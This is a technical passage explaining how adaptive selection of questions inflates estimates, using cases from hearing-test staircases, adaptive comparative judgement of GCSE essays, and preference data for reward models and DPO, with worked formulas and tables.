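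The repeated trials remove the slope bias. For the level with a true probability of 33%, the ordinary staircase gives an average estimate of 23% after ten trials. With the repeated trials, the average is between 30% and 36%, depending on how the analysis fills in untested levels. Longer runs narrow this range, which stays centered on the true value.

Slope bias arises when the same answers are used both to choose later questions and to estimate the slope. Concentrating trials near the threshold makes the slope estimate less precise but does not by itself make it steeper. Discarding half the answers removes this bias, but other remedies waste less data.

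### Why more answers help

Statisticians have long known that estimates from adaptive designs usually keep the large-sample properties of estimates from fixed ones. Kristensen, Bødkergaard and Bibby (2022), in *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs*, show that this holds for staircases, which seems at odds with a slope that is still 20% too steep after 100 trials. Their formula for the bias at a single level resolves the conflict:

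$$\text{bias} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(T, \hat p)}{E[T]}$$

Here $T$ is the number of trials the level receives, and the covariance measures whether $T$ and the estimate rise and fall together. A fixed list sets $T$ in advance, so the covariance is zero. In the two-trial example, high estimates go with two trials and low estimates with one. The covariance is 0.144 and the average number of trials is 1.8, so the bias is −0.08, the difference between 0.72 and 0.80. As a level receives more trials, the denominator grows and the bias shrinks.

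The estimate also depends on how one combines the answers from different people. Suppose 1,000 listeners with $p = 0.8$ take the two-trial test. The first tone gets 800 "yes" answers, and 640 of those listeners say "yes" again, for a total of 1,440 "yes" answers to 1,800 tones, or exactly 80%. But the average of the 1,000 individual estimates is 72%, and recruiting more listeners would not change it. The average gives a listener who got one tone as much weight as a listener who got two, whereas the pooled count weights every answer equally.

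Kristensen and colleagues simulated experiments with 25 to 100 people and 25 to 100 trials each, on ten stimulus levels, and repeated every combination 1,000 times. They analysed everyone's answers together and found a slope bias of only a few per cent, which shrank as people and trials were added. This is compatible with the simulations that showed a 10% or 20% bias, because those fitted a separate curve to each run of 100 answers, while Kristensen and colleagues fitted one curve to at least 625.

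In their simulations, the staircase's slope estimates still had a larger typical error than those from a fixed design, especially in small samples, while its midpoint estimates were as good or slightly better. They describe this as a dilemma, because an adaptive design gathers information more efficiently but may need extra answers to overcome the bias it introduces.

More trials help only if they test the levels where early errors need correcting. Some adaptive procedures take smaller steps as the test goes on, so that they settle at the threshold. For such procedures, an exact calculation gives a curve about twice as steep as the true one, whether the run has 10, 20 or 30 trials. The extra trials fall near the threshold, so early errors at levels further away remain uncorrected. A rule for selecting preference questions could have the same weakness if it moves toward ever more closely matched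 pairs. It may collect a huge number of answers overall while the lopsided pairs still have only the few they got at the start.

### Why the likelihood needs no correction

The bias may suggest that the fitting formula ought to take account of the selection rule. Usually it does not have to. Let $x_t$ be the level on trial $t$, $y_t$ the answer, and θ the unknown threshold and slope. The probability of everything that happened in the test is

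$$\prod_t P(y_t \mid x_t, \theta) \;\times\; \prod_t P(x_t \mid \text{earlier levels and answers})$$

The first product describes the listener, and the second describes the rule that picked the levels. A staircase picks each level using only the recorded levels and answers, so for a given record the second product is the same for every value of θ. Multiplying a function by a constant does not move its peak, so the values of θ that best fit the answers are the same as if the levels had been set in advance.

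The argument also applies to Bayesian methods such as QUEST. The constant multiplies the weight of every θ equally, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. A posterior calculated from adaptively chosen questions therefore needs no adjustment either.

The likelihood can be correct even when the average estimate is wrong, because the likelihood compares explanations of the one set of answers actually collected, while bias is an average over all the sets that might have occurred. The selection rule affects how often each of those sets occurs and how many trials it contains.

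Suppose that before the two-trial test every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The posterior mean is then 75% after "yes, yes", 50% after "yes, no" and 33% after a single "no". These figures are right in the Bayesian sense. If listeners vary as the prior assumes, those who answer "yes, yes" have an average $p$ of 75%. But for listeners whose $p$ is 0.8, the posterior mean averages 63%, which is too low. Most of that shortfall comes from the prior, which pulls estimates towards the middle and would give an average of 65% even if everyone got two trials. The retest rule accounts for the other two percentage points.

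The argument holds only if the selection depends solely on recorded data. If an audiologist turns the volume down because the listener looks bored, the choice of level carries information about the listener that the likelihood leaves out. Something similar could happen with preference queries if annotators skip the pairs they find hardest and nobody records the skips.

The model of the answers also has to be right. In the formula above, each answer depends only on the current level and a fixed θ. Kristensen and colleagues warn that learning and fatigue would make the true curve shift over time, and that an adaptive design might have trouble tracking it. The bias might then not fade as it did in their simulations.

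### Assuming the wrong slope

QUEST avoids a badly estimated slope by assuming a value for it. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999) object in *Fitting the psychometric function* that the chosen value often has no justification, and that a wrong value can bias the threshold estimate by an unknown amount.

*Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* measured people's slopes, which differed too much for any single slope to come close to fitting everyone. In the experiments, 260 adults and children looked for a patch that stood out in depth. The difference between the images shown to the two eyes, called disparity, determined how hard the patch was to see. On average, people went from almost guessing to almost perfect over a range of disparities spanning a factor of between 10 and 20, but individual ranges spanned anywhere from a factor of about 1.07 to a factor of about 3,000.

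The same work simulated tests of 30 trials with various assumed slopes. Assuming too steep a slope did more harm than assuming too shallow a one. The steep assumption pushed threshold estimates up with two alternatives and down with four. Tests of 100 trials gave very similar results. The work recommends erring towards a shallow curve by assuming a range wider than that of 60% to 80% of the population.

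A likely reason for the asymmetry is that assuming a steep curve makes every answer look almost conclusive. The listener in the earlier example has a threshold of 20, 24 or 28 decibels, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the true threshold is 28, and this person's curve is shallow enough to give a 30% chance of hearing a 24-decibel tone, two "yes" answers in a row at 24 decibels will happen 9% of the time. A method that assumes the correct shallow curve still gives the true threshold a probability of 8% afterwards. If the method assumes a steep curve, on which the chance of hearing the tone is only 1%, that probability falls to about 1 in 15,000. The test will then spend its next trials on much quieter tones and need many more answers to recover.

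Other fixed assumptions can cause larger errors. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated people who see depth well at moderate disparities but lose it again at large ones, so their curve rises and then falls. Every method that assumed a steadily rising curve overestimated or underestimated the threshold, with a median bias above 4,000%, and increasing the number of trials from 60 to 120 made little difference. When the methods allowed for a fall, the median bias was under 5%.

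Wrong assumptions also biased estimates from fixed lists. For simulated people whose curves rose steadily, the adaptive methods kept the median bias below 1%, while constant stimuli gave more than 3.5%. Chopin and colleagues attribute part of the larger bias to their own analysis, which fixed the lapse rate at 1.75% although the simulated people's rates ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%. Slope bias comes from having too few answers in the right places, but errors from a wrong model can persist however many answers are collected.

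### What an inflated scale would do to a policy

A reward model has no slope parameter, so the equivalent of slope bias would be score differences that are too large. A selection rule could produce such differences. For example, suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, and the system asks two people which they prefer. If they agree, it stops asking about that pair. If they disagree, it asks two more.

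| First two answers | Probability | Average share preferring A at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer A | 0.49 | 100% |
| One each | 0.42 | 60% |
| Both prefer B | 0.09 | 0% |

The overall average is 74.2% instead of 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share of 70% corresponds to a score difference of 0.85, and 74.2% to 1.06, about 25% more. The rule spends its questions where the answer is in doubt. Like a staircase procedure, it stops asking about pairs that look lopsided by chance, which leaves those errors in place, but keeps asking about pairs that look close, which corrects theirs. Adaptive judging of school essays has also produced inflated scales.

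The consequences for the policy follow from the formula for the optimal policy. Comparing two replies, training multiplies their reference odds by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

With a score difference of 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is $e^2$, or 7.4. If all the scores are 20% too large, the difference becomes 1.2 and the factor becomes $e^{2.4}$, or 11. Two replies that were equally likely under the reference policy would end up at 92% and 8% instead of 88% and 12%. Because the scale is in the exponent, the factor is inflated more when the difference is larger. For a true difference of 2, it goes from 55 to 122.

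In the bread example with β = 0.5, the policy changes as follows.

| Reply | Reference policy | Correct scores | Scores 20% too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 73% | 81% |
| B | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| C | 30% | 2% | 1% |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy rises from 0.72 to 0.91. The effect is the same as lowering β from 0.5 to 0.42. A test that checks only whether the reward model picks the better reply would not detect the problem.

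These are calculations, not measurements of a real system. The 20% figure comes from staircases with 100 answers from one listener, and the inflation in a reward model could be smaller, larger or absent. A reward model learns from many thousands of answers and uses the same parameters for all of them, so results on similar pairs may outweigh a chance result on one pair. The bias may also be smaller because the plain Bradley–Terry model fixes the point of indifference at a score difference of zero. In 30-trial psychophysics staircases, using the true threshold in the fit cut the slope bias from 39% to 9%. A reward model also has to estimate the scores, however, so it may benefit less.

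Developers might also cancel a uniform inflation without noticing. If they try several values of β and keep the one that gives the best policy, they will settle on a higher value. Uneven inflation would be harder to fix. If the scores are 20% too large for cooking questions, where the selection rule dropped most pairs early, and correct for medical ones, no single β suits both.

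## Does the same inflation appear when people compare pairs?

School assessment is a closer parallel to reward modelling than hearing tests are. In comparative judgement, examiners look at two pieces of students' work and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a score for each piece. The scores are in logits, as in the bread example. In *adaptive* comparative judgement, software uses the answers so far to pair pieces of similar estimated quality. Researchers have tested this method in simulations and with real examiners, and found that it inflates scores.

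### How the software pairs students' work

Alastair Pollitt, formerly of the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, devised the adaptive version for a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) gives an insider's account of the project. In its main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons between 357 portfolios of design work, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs.

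The software paired portfolios at random in the first round. In the next three rounds it paired those with the same number of wins, as in Swiss-system chess tournaments. After that, it estimated every portfolio's score at the end of each round and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, which gives the better portfolio 2-to-1 odds of winning. An answer about such a pair carries about 90% as much information as an answer about an evenly matched pair.

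The trial ended after 17 rounds with a reported reliability of 0.95, very high for school examinations. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays. Both figures measure what assessment researchers call scale separation reliability (SSR):

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

Here $SD$ is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. The SSR estimates the share of $SD^2$ that comes from real differences rather than estimation error. In the Goldsmiths trial the standard deviation was almost 3 and the typical standard error about 0.67, a ratio of 4.45, so the SSR was 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95.

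The formula uses only values from the fitted model. If the pairing had doubled the spread of the scores without changing their standard errors, the correct standard deviation would be 1.5 and the SSR only 0.80. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) contrasts the SSR with true reliability, which is the squared correlation between estimated and true scores. Researchers can calculate true reliability only in simulations.

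### Coin tosses that look reliable

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can push the SSR above 0.8 even when the judgements are random. Random judgements reflect no real differences, so the correct value is zero.

This can happen because the Bradley–Terry model sets an essay's score at its opponents' level plus the logarithm of the odds of beating them. An essay that wins three of its four comparisons gets log 3, or 1.1, if its opponents all have a score of 0, and 2.1 if they all have a score of 1. Suppose that judges decide by tossing coins. Under random pairing, a lucky essay meets lucky and unlucky opponents alike, and their luck roughly cancels out. Adaptive pairing matches it with other lucky essays, so when it wins again, their luck also raises its score. The scores of unlucky essays fall in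 the same way.

Comparisons between the two groups would soon show that neither is better, but the software schedules few of them because their outcome looks obvious. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, explain the inflation similarly, saying that the first few answers are unreliable and that choosing pairs based on them makes contradictory answers less likely. A staircase procedure has the same weakness.

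The problem remains even when essays really differ in quality. A weak essay that is first compared with other weak essays may win several comparisons and get a high initial score. *Text Mining to Alleviate the Cold-Start Problem of Adaptive Comparative Judgments* (2022) points out that it may then take many more comparisons to bring the score down. The same paper cites Bramley's finding that a true reliability of 0.70 can appear as an SSR of 0.95. Organisers often stop collecting judgements once the SSR reaches a target, so an inflated SSR can lead them to stop too early.

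Computer-adaptive tests, which give each student questions of suitable difficulty, largely avoid this inflation. Verhavert and colleagues explain that test developers fix the difficulty of every question beforehand, in a study with several hundred students. A lucky answer can therefore raise a student's score without changing the question's difficulty. In adaptive comparative judgement, the scores of both items in a pair are still changing, as they are when a reward model is being trained.

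### The same 150 essays under two pairing rules

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real assessments. But Pollitt's own simulations took a "realistic" spread of scores from earlier adaptive studies, and Bramley's claim was that adaptive pairing had inflated those spreads. This made Pollitt's reasoning circular, and real judgements were needed to settle the question.

Vitello and Bramley (2017) reported such a test in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*. They used 150 English essays from the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. Each essay was a diary entry or blog on "…and it made me change my mind", according to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*. One group of examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs, and a separate group compared random pairs. The adaptive group also compared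 every possible pair among 20 of the essays. One examiner dropped out of that part, and the researchers discarded the answers of another, who was inconsistent with the rest and averaged one second per comparison. That left 17 comparisons per essay instead of 19.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed the data and set out the original results:

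| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |

The adaptive scores were about three times as spread out as the scores from all the data combined. An essay one standard deviation above average would beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale and 82% of the time on the combined scale. Disagreement between the two groups of examiners may have compressed the combined scale somewhat, but it could hardly account for a threefold difference, especially since the random pairs alone gave a spread similar to that of the combined scale.

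The SSR was 0.97 for the adaptive study and 0.72 for the random one. After the researchers used the all-play-all comparisons to correct the stretched scale, the adaptive study's SSR fell to 0.84.

The correction reduces the number of comparisons that adaptive pairing seems to save. Dividing the SSR by 1 − SSR gives the ratio of real variance to error variance, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. This ratio is 32 for adaptive pairing's reported SSR of 0.97, 5.3 for its corrected SSR of 0.84, and 2.6 for random pairing's SSR of 0.72. Random pairing would therefore need more than ten times as many comparisons to match adaptive pairing according to the reported figure, but only about twice as many according to the corrected one.

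Even the twofold saving is uncertain. More reliable scores should correlate more strongly with other measures of the same skill. But Vitello and Bramley found that the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly, both with the principal examiner's marks for the same essays and with marks for a different essay. Different examiners judged the adaptive and random pairs, so differences between the examiners may explain this result.

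### Changes to the software

Kimbell recounts that Digital Assess, the company that ran Pollitt's software, had by then run into a problem in a study for the International Baccalaureate. Two teams judged the same essays, and the SSR was 0.95, but the teams' rank orders correlated at only 0.64. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in what the teams valued, which no pairing rule could remove. In two studies of mathematics work, by contrast, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, close to the SSR of around 0.9.

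Rangel-Smith and Lynch then simulated the software with various pairing rules and spreads of quality. They recommended that it pair pieces at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, instead of 0.67, and that users not trust the SSR until each piece has been through 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and a minimum of 15 rounds were sensible, but asked whether adaptivity was worthwhile, since random pairs produce a secure result with somewhat more judging.

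The formula for Fisher information, $p(1-p)$, gives a rough answer. The table assumes that the estimated gaps are correct and that true scores follow a bell curve.

| Pairs | Chance that the better piece wins | Information per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 logits apart | 66% | 0.22 |
| 1.5 logits apart | 82% | 0.15 |
| 2.5 logits apart | 92% | 0.07 |
| Random, true standard deviation 1.9 | varies | 0.12 |
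| Random, true standard deviation 6.6 | varies | 0.04 |

With a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, a gap of 1.5 yields only slightly more information than random pairing, and a gap of 2.5 yields less. With a standard deviation of 6.6, which Rangel-Smith and Lynch associated with expert judges, a gap of 1.5 yields more than three times as much information as random pairing. Anyone who takes the standard deviation from an inflated adaptive scale will therefore overestimate the benefit of adaptive pairing. However, the real gaps may be smaller than the estimated ones, which would make the adaptive answers more informative than the table suggests.

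Providers reached different conclusions. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme, according to Hamilton and Tawn. RM Education bought the Goldsmiths algorithm, and Kimbell reports that it adopted the recommended changes in its product RM Compare.

The company's more recent advice is harder to reconcile with those recommendations. For high-stakes assessments, RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* suggests planning for about ten comparisons per piece and adding more only if the SSR is still below 0.8. This follows *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), a meta-analysis of 101 datasets that found ten comparisons generally sufficient and proposed raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. But an adaptive session that stops after ten comparisons per piece has not reached the 12 or 15 rounds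 that Rangel-Smith and Lynch wanted before anyone relied on the SSR. A threshold of 0.8 also doesn't provide complete protection, since Bramley and Wheadon got higher values from random judgements.

### Estimating the scores with less bias

Wider gaps reduce the inflation by making the pairing less adaptive. Hamilton and Tawn instead kept the adaptive pairs and changed how they estimated the scores. Analysts already need some adjustment because a piece that wins every comparison would otherwise get an infinite score. The usual one, which No More Marking's software applies, adds a small number to each piece's count of wins:

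$$\varepsilon\left(1 - 2 \times \text{share of comparisons won}\right)$$

The number is negative for pieces that win more than half their comparisons, so it pulls high scores down, and it pulls low scores up. Hamilton and Tawn compared it with three alternatives, one of which replaces the actual share of wins with a predicted one:

$$\alpha\left(1 - 2 \times \text{average predicted chance of beating each other piece}\right)$$

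Suppose an excellent essay has won 7 of its 14 comparisons, all against other excellent essays. The usual adjustment is zero, because the essay won half. But if its average modelled chance of beating the other essays in the whole field is 95%, the alternative with α = 0.3 subtracts 0.27 wins. This alternative is equivalent to giving each essay 0.3 imaginary wins and 0.3 imaginary losses, spread evenly over all the others, including the weak ones that the software never paired it with.

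Both adjustments worked when Hamilton and Tawn simulated random pairing, with 100 pieces and 20 rounds. Under Swiss pairing, only the alternative recovered roughly the true spread, though it still made a few of the most extreme scores too extreme. The GCSE essays gave a similar result:

| Adjustment | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | not available | 1.52 |
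| Usual, ε = 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Alternative, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Alternative, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The figures are standard deviations of the scores. Setting α to 0.5 brings the spread from adaptive pairs into line with the spread from all the data, but appears to compress the scores from random pairs too much. The right value depends on how adaptive the pairing is and how much the essays really differ, and nobody knows in advance how much they differ.

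Hamilton and Tawn therefore also tried estimating the bias with a bootstrap, which treats the estimated scores as true, simulates new judgements with the same pairing rule, and estimates the scores again. If an essay with an estimated score of 2 averages 2.6 across the repetitions, the bootstrap subtracts the extra 0.6 from the original score, giving 1.4. With 40 repetitions per assessment, this removed almost all the bias in their simulations, whichever adjustment they started from. They could not apply it to the GCSE essays because the details of the pairing software were unavailable.

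### From essays to reward models

If a selection rule favours close pairs, a reward model could develop the same stretched scale. Verhavert and colleagues note that adaptive pairing matters less to someone who only needs a ranking. But the effect on a policy could be large. In the bread example with β = 1, tripling every score would raise reply A's share from 47% to 89%.

A measure of a reward model's certainty could also be misleading, as the SSR is. If all the variants in an ensemble learn from the same early answers, they may agree because they learned from the same chance results. A selection rule based on disagreement would then stop selecting the pairs that could correct them.

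Accuracy on the selected pairs is a poor check too. If every pair is 0.67 logits apart, even someone who knew all the true scores could predict only 66% of people's choices. For pairs 3 logits apart, the limit is 95%. Changing the selection rule can therefore raise or lower measured accuracy even when the reward model is no better or worse. Testing on the answers used for training also inflates accuracy, because reproducing chance results in those answers counts as predicting correctly.

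The inflation may not be the same size for language models. Each GCSE essay had its own score, based on about 14 comparisons. A language model keeps writing new replies, many of which people see only once, so a single reply has little chance to win several comparisons by luck. Because the reward model scores all replies with the same parameters, luck would have to inflate the score for a feature, such as opening with a summary. The inflation might then be slight for common features and larger for those that occur in only a few queries, such as discussion of a rare disease.

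The selection rule also matters, because luck stacks only when the rule matches high scores with high scores and low with low. Rules that pair a likely good reply with a likely bad one, like the most successful ones in the experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, keep comparing the two ends of the scale.

Developers can measure how much the scores are stretched by having people judge a set of pairs fixed before training, much as in the all-play-all comparisons. If the reward model predicts that people will prefer certain replies 99% of the time, but they choose them 82% of the time, its scores are too far apart.

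## When does the choice of questions change what is learned, even with unlimited answers?

Unlike the inflated slopes and scores described so far, some errors remain however many answers people give. They come from misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces how people choose. A misspecified model has to get some questions wrong, and the mix of questions people answer determines which ones.

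### Fitting the wrong model

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* by fitting a straight line to a curve. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ and the model is a line through the origin. If the data cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.75. If they cover only the lower half of the range, the slope is 0.375, and more data from the lower half would only confirm it. A model that included $x^2$ would recover the true curve from either sample.

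Active learning bias is the extra error on the target questions that comes from asking an unrepresentative set of questions. In one group of simulations, the true curve was quadratic, and adaptive selection picked the points that would reveal most about the model's parameters. It reached the lowest achievable error sooner than random selection when the model was quadratic or cubic, but ended up with a higher error than random selection when the model was a straight line. The most informative points for fitting a straight line are at the two ends of the range, so adaptive selection undersampled the middle.

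In these simulations, the rule would have picked the same points whatever the answers were. The bias therefore has a different cause from slope bias, and repeating each question would not remove it.

### Simulated choices between gambles

Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in preference learning. Their simulated people chose whether to accept a gamble, such as an even chance of winning or losing $10, or to decline and keep what they had. There were 200 possible gambles. The fitted model was a simple version of expected utility theory, in which a gamble with probability $p$ of winning $G$ and probability $1-p$ of losing $L$ has the value

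$$V = pG^{\alpha} - (1-p)L^{\alpha}$$

and the chance of accepting it is a logistic function of $V$. The only unknown is α, which sets how quickly extra money loses its appeal. The selection rule picked the gamble with the highest expected information gain, as Kontsevich and Tyler's method does with tones.

In the first experiment, the simulated people followed expected utility theory. Adaptive and random selection both came close to the best possible predictions within 100 questions, and adaptive selection did so faster.

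In the second experiment, people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. They gave losses up to twice the weight of gains and treated probabilities as less extreme than they are. No value of α can reproduce this, because the model predicts that people will accept the even $10 gamble half the time whatever α is. Someone with α = 0.5 who counts losses double would accept it only 17% of the time, even without misjudging the probabilities. Over 1,000 runs, the model predicted choices across all 200 gambles less accurately when questions were selected adaptively than when they were selected at random. The bias tended to be larger when the model fitted worse.

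Assuming that people choose more randomly than they really do reduced the bias. In the straight-line simulations, assuming ten times as much noise eliminated it. The rule could have picked better points, or the fitted model could have made less confident predictions. To find out which mattered, Sloman and colleagues kept the original points and changed only the noise assumed in the fit. The bias shrank almost as much, so the less confident predictions account for nearly all of the improvement. However, assuming more noise also means that each answer supports weaker conclusions.

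This remedy may not carry over to reward models. In the gambles model, the sums of money limit how large $V$ can get, but a reward model can offset the assumption by enlarging its scores. Assuming that people sometimes answer completely at random, as Christiano and colleagues did, does limit how confident the predictions can be.

### What a reward model converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what the usual way of fitting a Bradley–Terry model achieves when the model is wrong. With unlimited answers, the average loss per comparison is

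$$\text{loss} = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\, D_{KL}\big(P_{ij} \,\|\, Q_{ij}\big)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the share of queries that show outputs $i$ and $j$, $P_{ij}$ is the share of people who prefer $i$, and $Q_{ij}$ is the share the model predicts. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two shares match. If the model can match every pair, it will do so regardless of how often each pair appears. If it can't, the weights $w_{ij}$ determine which pairs it predicts accurately, and a pair that nobody sees has no influence.

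*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a sharper result for direct preference optimisation (DPO). It assumes that each query draws both outputs independently from one sampling distribution that gives every output some chance of appearing. The solution is then the same for every such distribution if and only if people's preferences exactly follow a Bradley–Terry model.

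One direction of the proof follows from the formula above, since the true scores make every divergence zero. For the other direction, suppose that one set of scores is optimal for every sampling distribution. It is then optimal for a distribution that produces outputs $i$ and $j$ almost all the time, so it has to match people's choices between those two. The same argument works for every other pair, so a single set of scores matches all of them, which is what the Bradley–Terry model requires.

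The result also covers reward models that give each reply its own score, because DPO minimises the same loss. DPO replaces the score with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy.

### Scores rank outputs by average win rate

If preferences don't follow a Bradley–Terry model, what do the scores measure? The answer comes from setting the slope of the loss to zero. Let $\mu_j$ be the share of output $j$ in the sampling distribution, $r_j$ its score, and σ the logistic function. The part of the loss that depends on the scores is

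$$-\sum_{i,j} \mu_i \mu_j P_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating with respect to $r_i$ and using $P_{ji} = 1 - P_{ij}$ gives

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

The left side is the actual average win rate of output $i$ against outputs from the sampling distribution. The right side is the win rate the model predicts, which rises with $r_i$. An output with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score.

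Suppose people ask for a birthday toast. Reply A teases the guest of honour, B is warm, and C is a clumsy version of B. Sixty percent of users enjoy teasing and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40% dislike it and rank them B, C, A. Users in both groups almost never choose against their own ranking. So about 60% choose A over B, about 60% choose A over C, and almost everyone chooses B over C.

When the opponent is A or B, reply A's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than B's, counting a reply against itself as 50%. When the opponent is C, A's win rate is 40 points lower. Overall, A leads by

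$$0.1(1-\mu_C) - 0.4\mu_C = 0.1 - 0.5\mu_C$$

A therefore scores highest if C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled outputs, and B scores highest if C makes up more. The table assumes that A and B are equally common.

| Share of C | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Share preferring A to B, according to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.5% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 20% | 56% | 56% | 50% |
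| 33% | 56.7% | 63.3% | 42% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 32% |

The true figure for the last column is 60% in every row. Unlimited answers would not change the table, and neither would more parameters per reply, since each reply already has its own score.

Small differences in scores can have a large effect on the policy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for the penalty β. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy would produce A about 8 times as often as B if C made up 10% of the sample, but B about 21 times as often as A if C made up a third.

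Which of the two rankings is correct depends on the target distribution someone chooses, meaning the outputs that a reply should be judged against. Most users are better off with A if the alternative is usually a well-written warm toast, but B more often improves on the alternative if it is usually a clumsy draft. If developers don't choose a target, the sampling distribution becomes the target by default. With policy-dependent querying, training that makes C rarer can then reverse the ranking even though nobody's taste has changed.

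Chen and colleagues study identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO that also ranks outputs by average win rate when the reference policy is uniform. For any number of outputs above two, they construct preferences with a clear order from best to worst, but where the method can rank the best output in any position except last, depending on the sampling distribution.

Sampling cannot reverse the order of the outputs, however, if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that if people tend to prefer $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, the majority for $i$ over $k$ is at least as large as either of the other two. A better output then does at least as well as a worse one against every alternative, so its average win rate is at least as high under any sampling distribution. The toasts violate this condition because only 60% prefer A to C while nearly everyone prefers B to C. Even with strong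 transitivity, the gaps between scores, and hence how far the policy moves, can still depend on the sample.

### When the pairs are not independent

A selection rule usually picks both outputs together, so different outputs face different opponents. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. If the rule pairs only A with C and B with C, the fitted scores put A 0.4 above C and B 4.6 above C. The model then predicts that over 98% of people prefer B to A, when in fact 40% do. If the rule pairs only A with B and A with C, then B and C get equal scores, although nearly everyone prefers B to C.

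In both cases the model perfectly fits every pair it has seen, so testing it on those pairs would not reveal the error, and collecting more answers about them would not correct it. Testing it on the third pair would reveal the error.

### How badly users can fare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the harm with a quantity they call distortion. Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each output. Distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

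Each user's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, in which a consistency parameter $k$ multiplies differences in utility. At $k = 4.6$, a user choosing between their best and worst possible outputs picks the best one 99% of the time. The problem arises because a single set of scores must represent all users.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user answers only one question. Suppose 10% of users give a special output a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 90% give the special output 0 and everything else 0.047. With $k = 4.6$, people are evenly split on every pair, because the minority can choose the special output at most 100% of the time, however strongly they prefer it. The special output has an average utility of 0.1 and the others 0.043, but no method could identify it from these answers. For this value of $k$, every method has a worst-case distortion of at least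 2.34.

When nothing limits how far the policy may move and the two outputs in each pair are independent, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of that figure, about 5.5. It can grow much faster when the policy has to stay close to a reference policy. The example behind this result has three outputs. With $k = 4.6$, suitable utilities would be:

| Users | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
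| 5% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

About 70% of people would pick option a over option b, but b beats option c 5.9% of the time, while a beats c 5.0% of the time. If c appears a hundred times as often as a or b, almost every question about a or b compares it with c, so b gets a higher score than a.

This would not matter if the policy could produce c. But suppose c is so rare in the reference policy that the limit on divergence rules it out, while a and b are equally likely. The limit allows the policy to shift almost all its probability to either a or b, and RLHF picks b. Average utility is then about 0.05 instead of 0.21.

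As people become more consistent, a smaller minority can put b ahead. With $k = 10$, 0.02% is enough, and users get about one five-hundredth of the utility they could have had. Without the limit on divergence, utility would fall by a factor of about 25 at worst. However, the questions would have to feature c over 20,000 times as often as a or b, while the reference policy almost never produced c. Drawing questions from a policy close to the reference would avoid this mismatch, which is a point in favour of policy-dependent querying, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the questions come from the reference policy itself.

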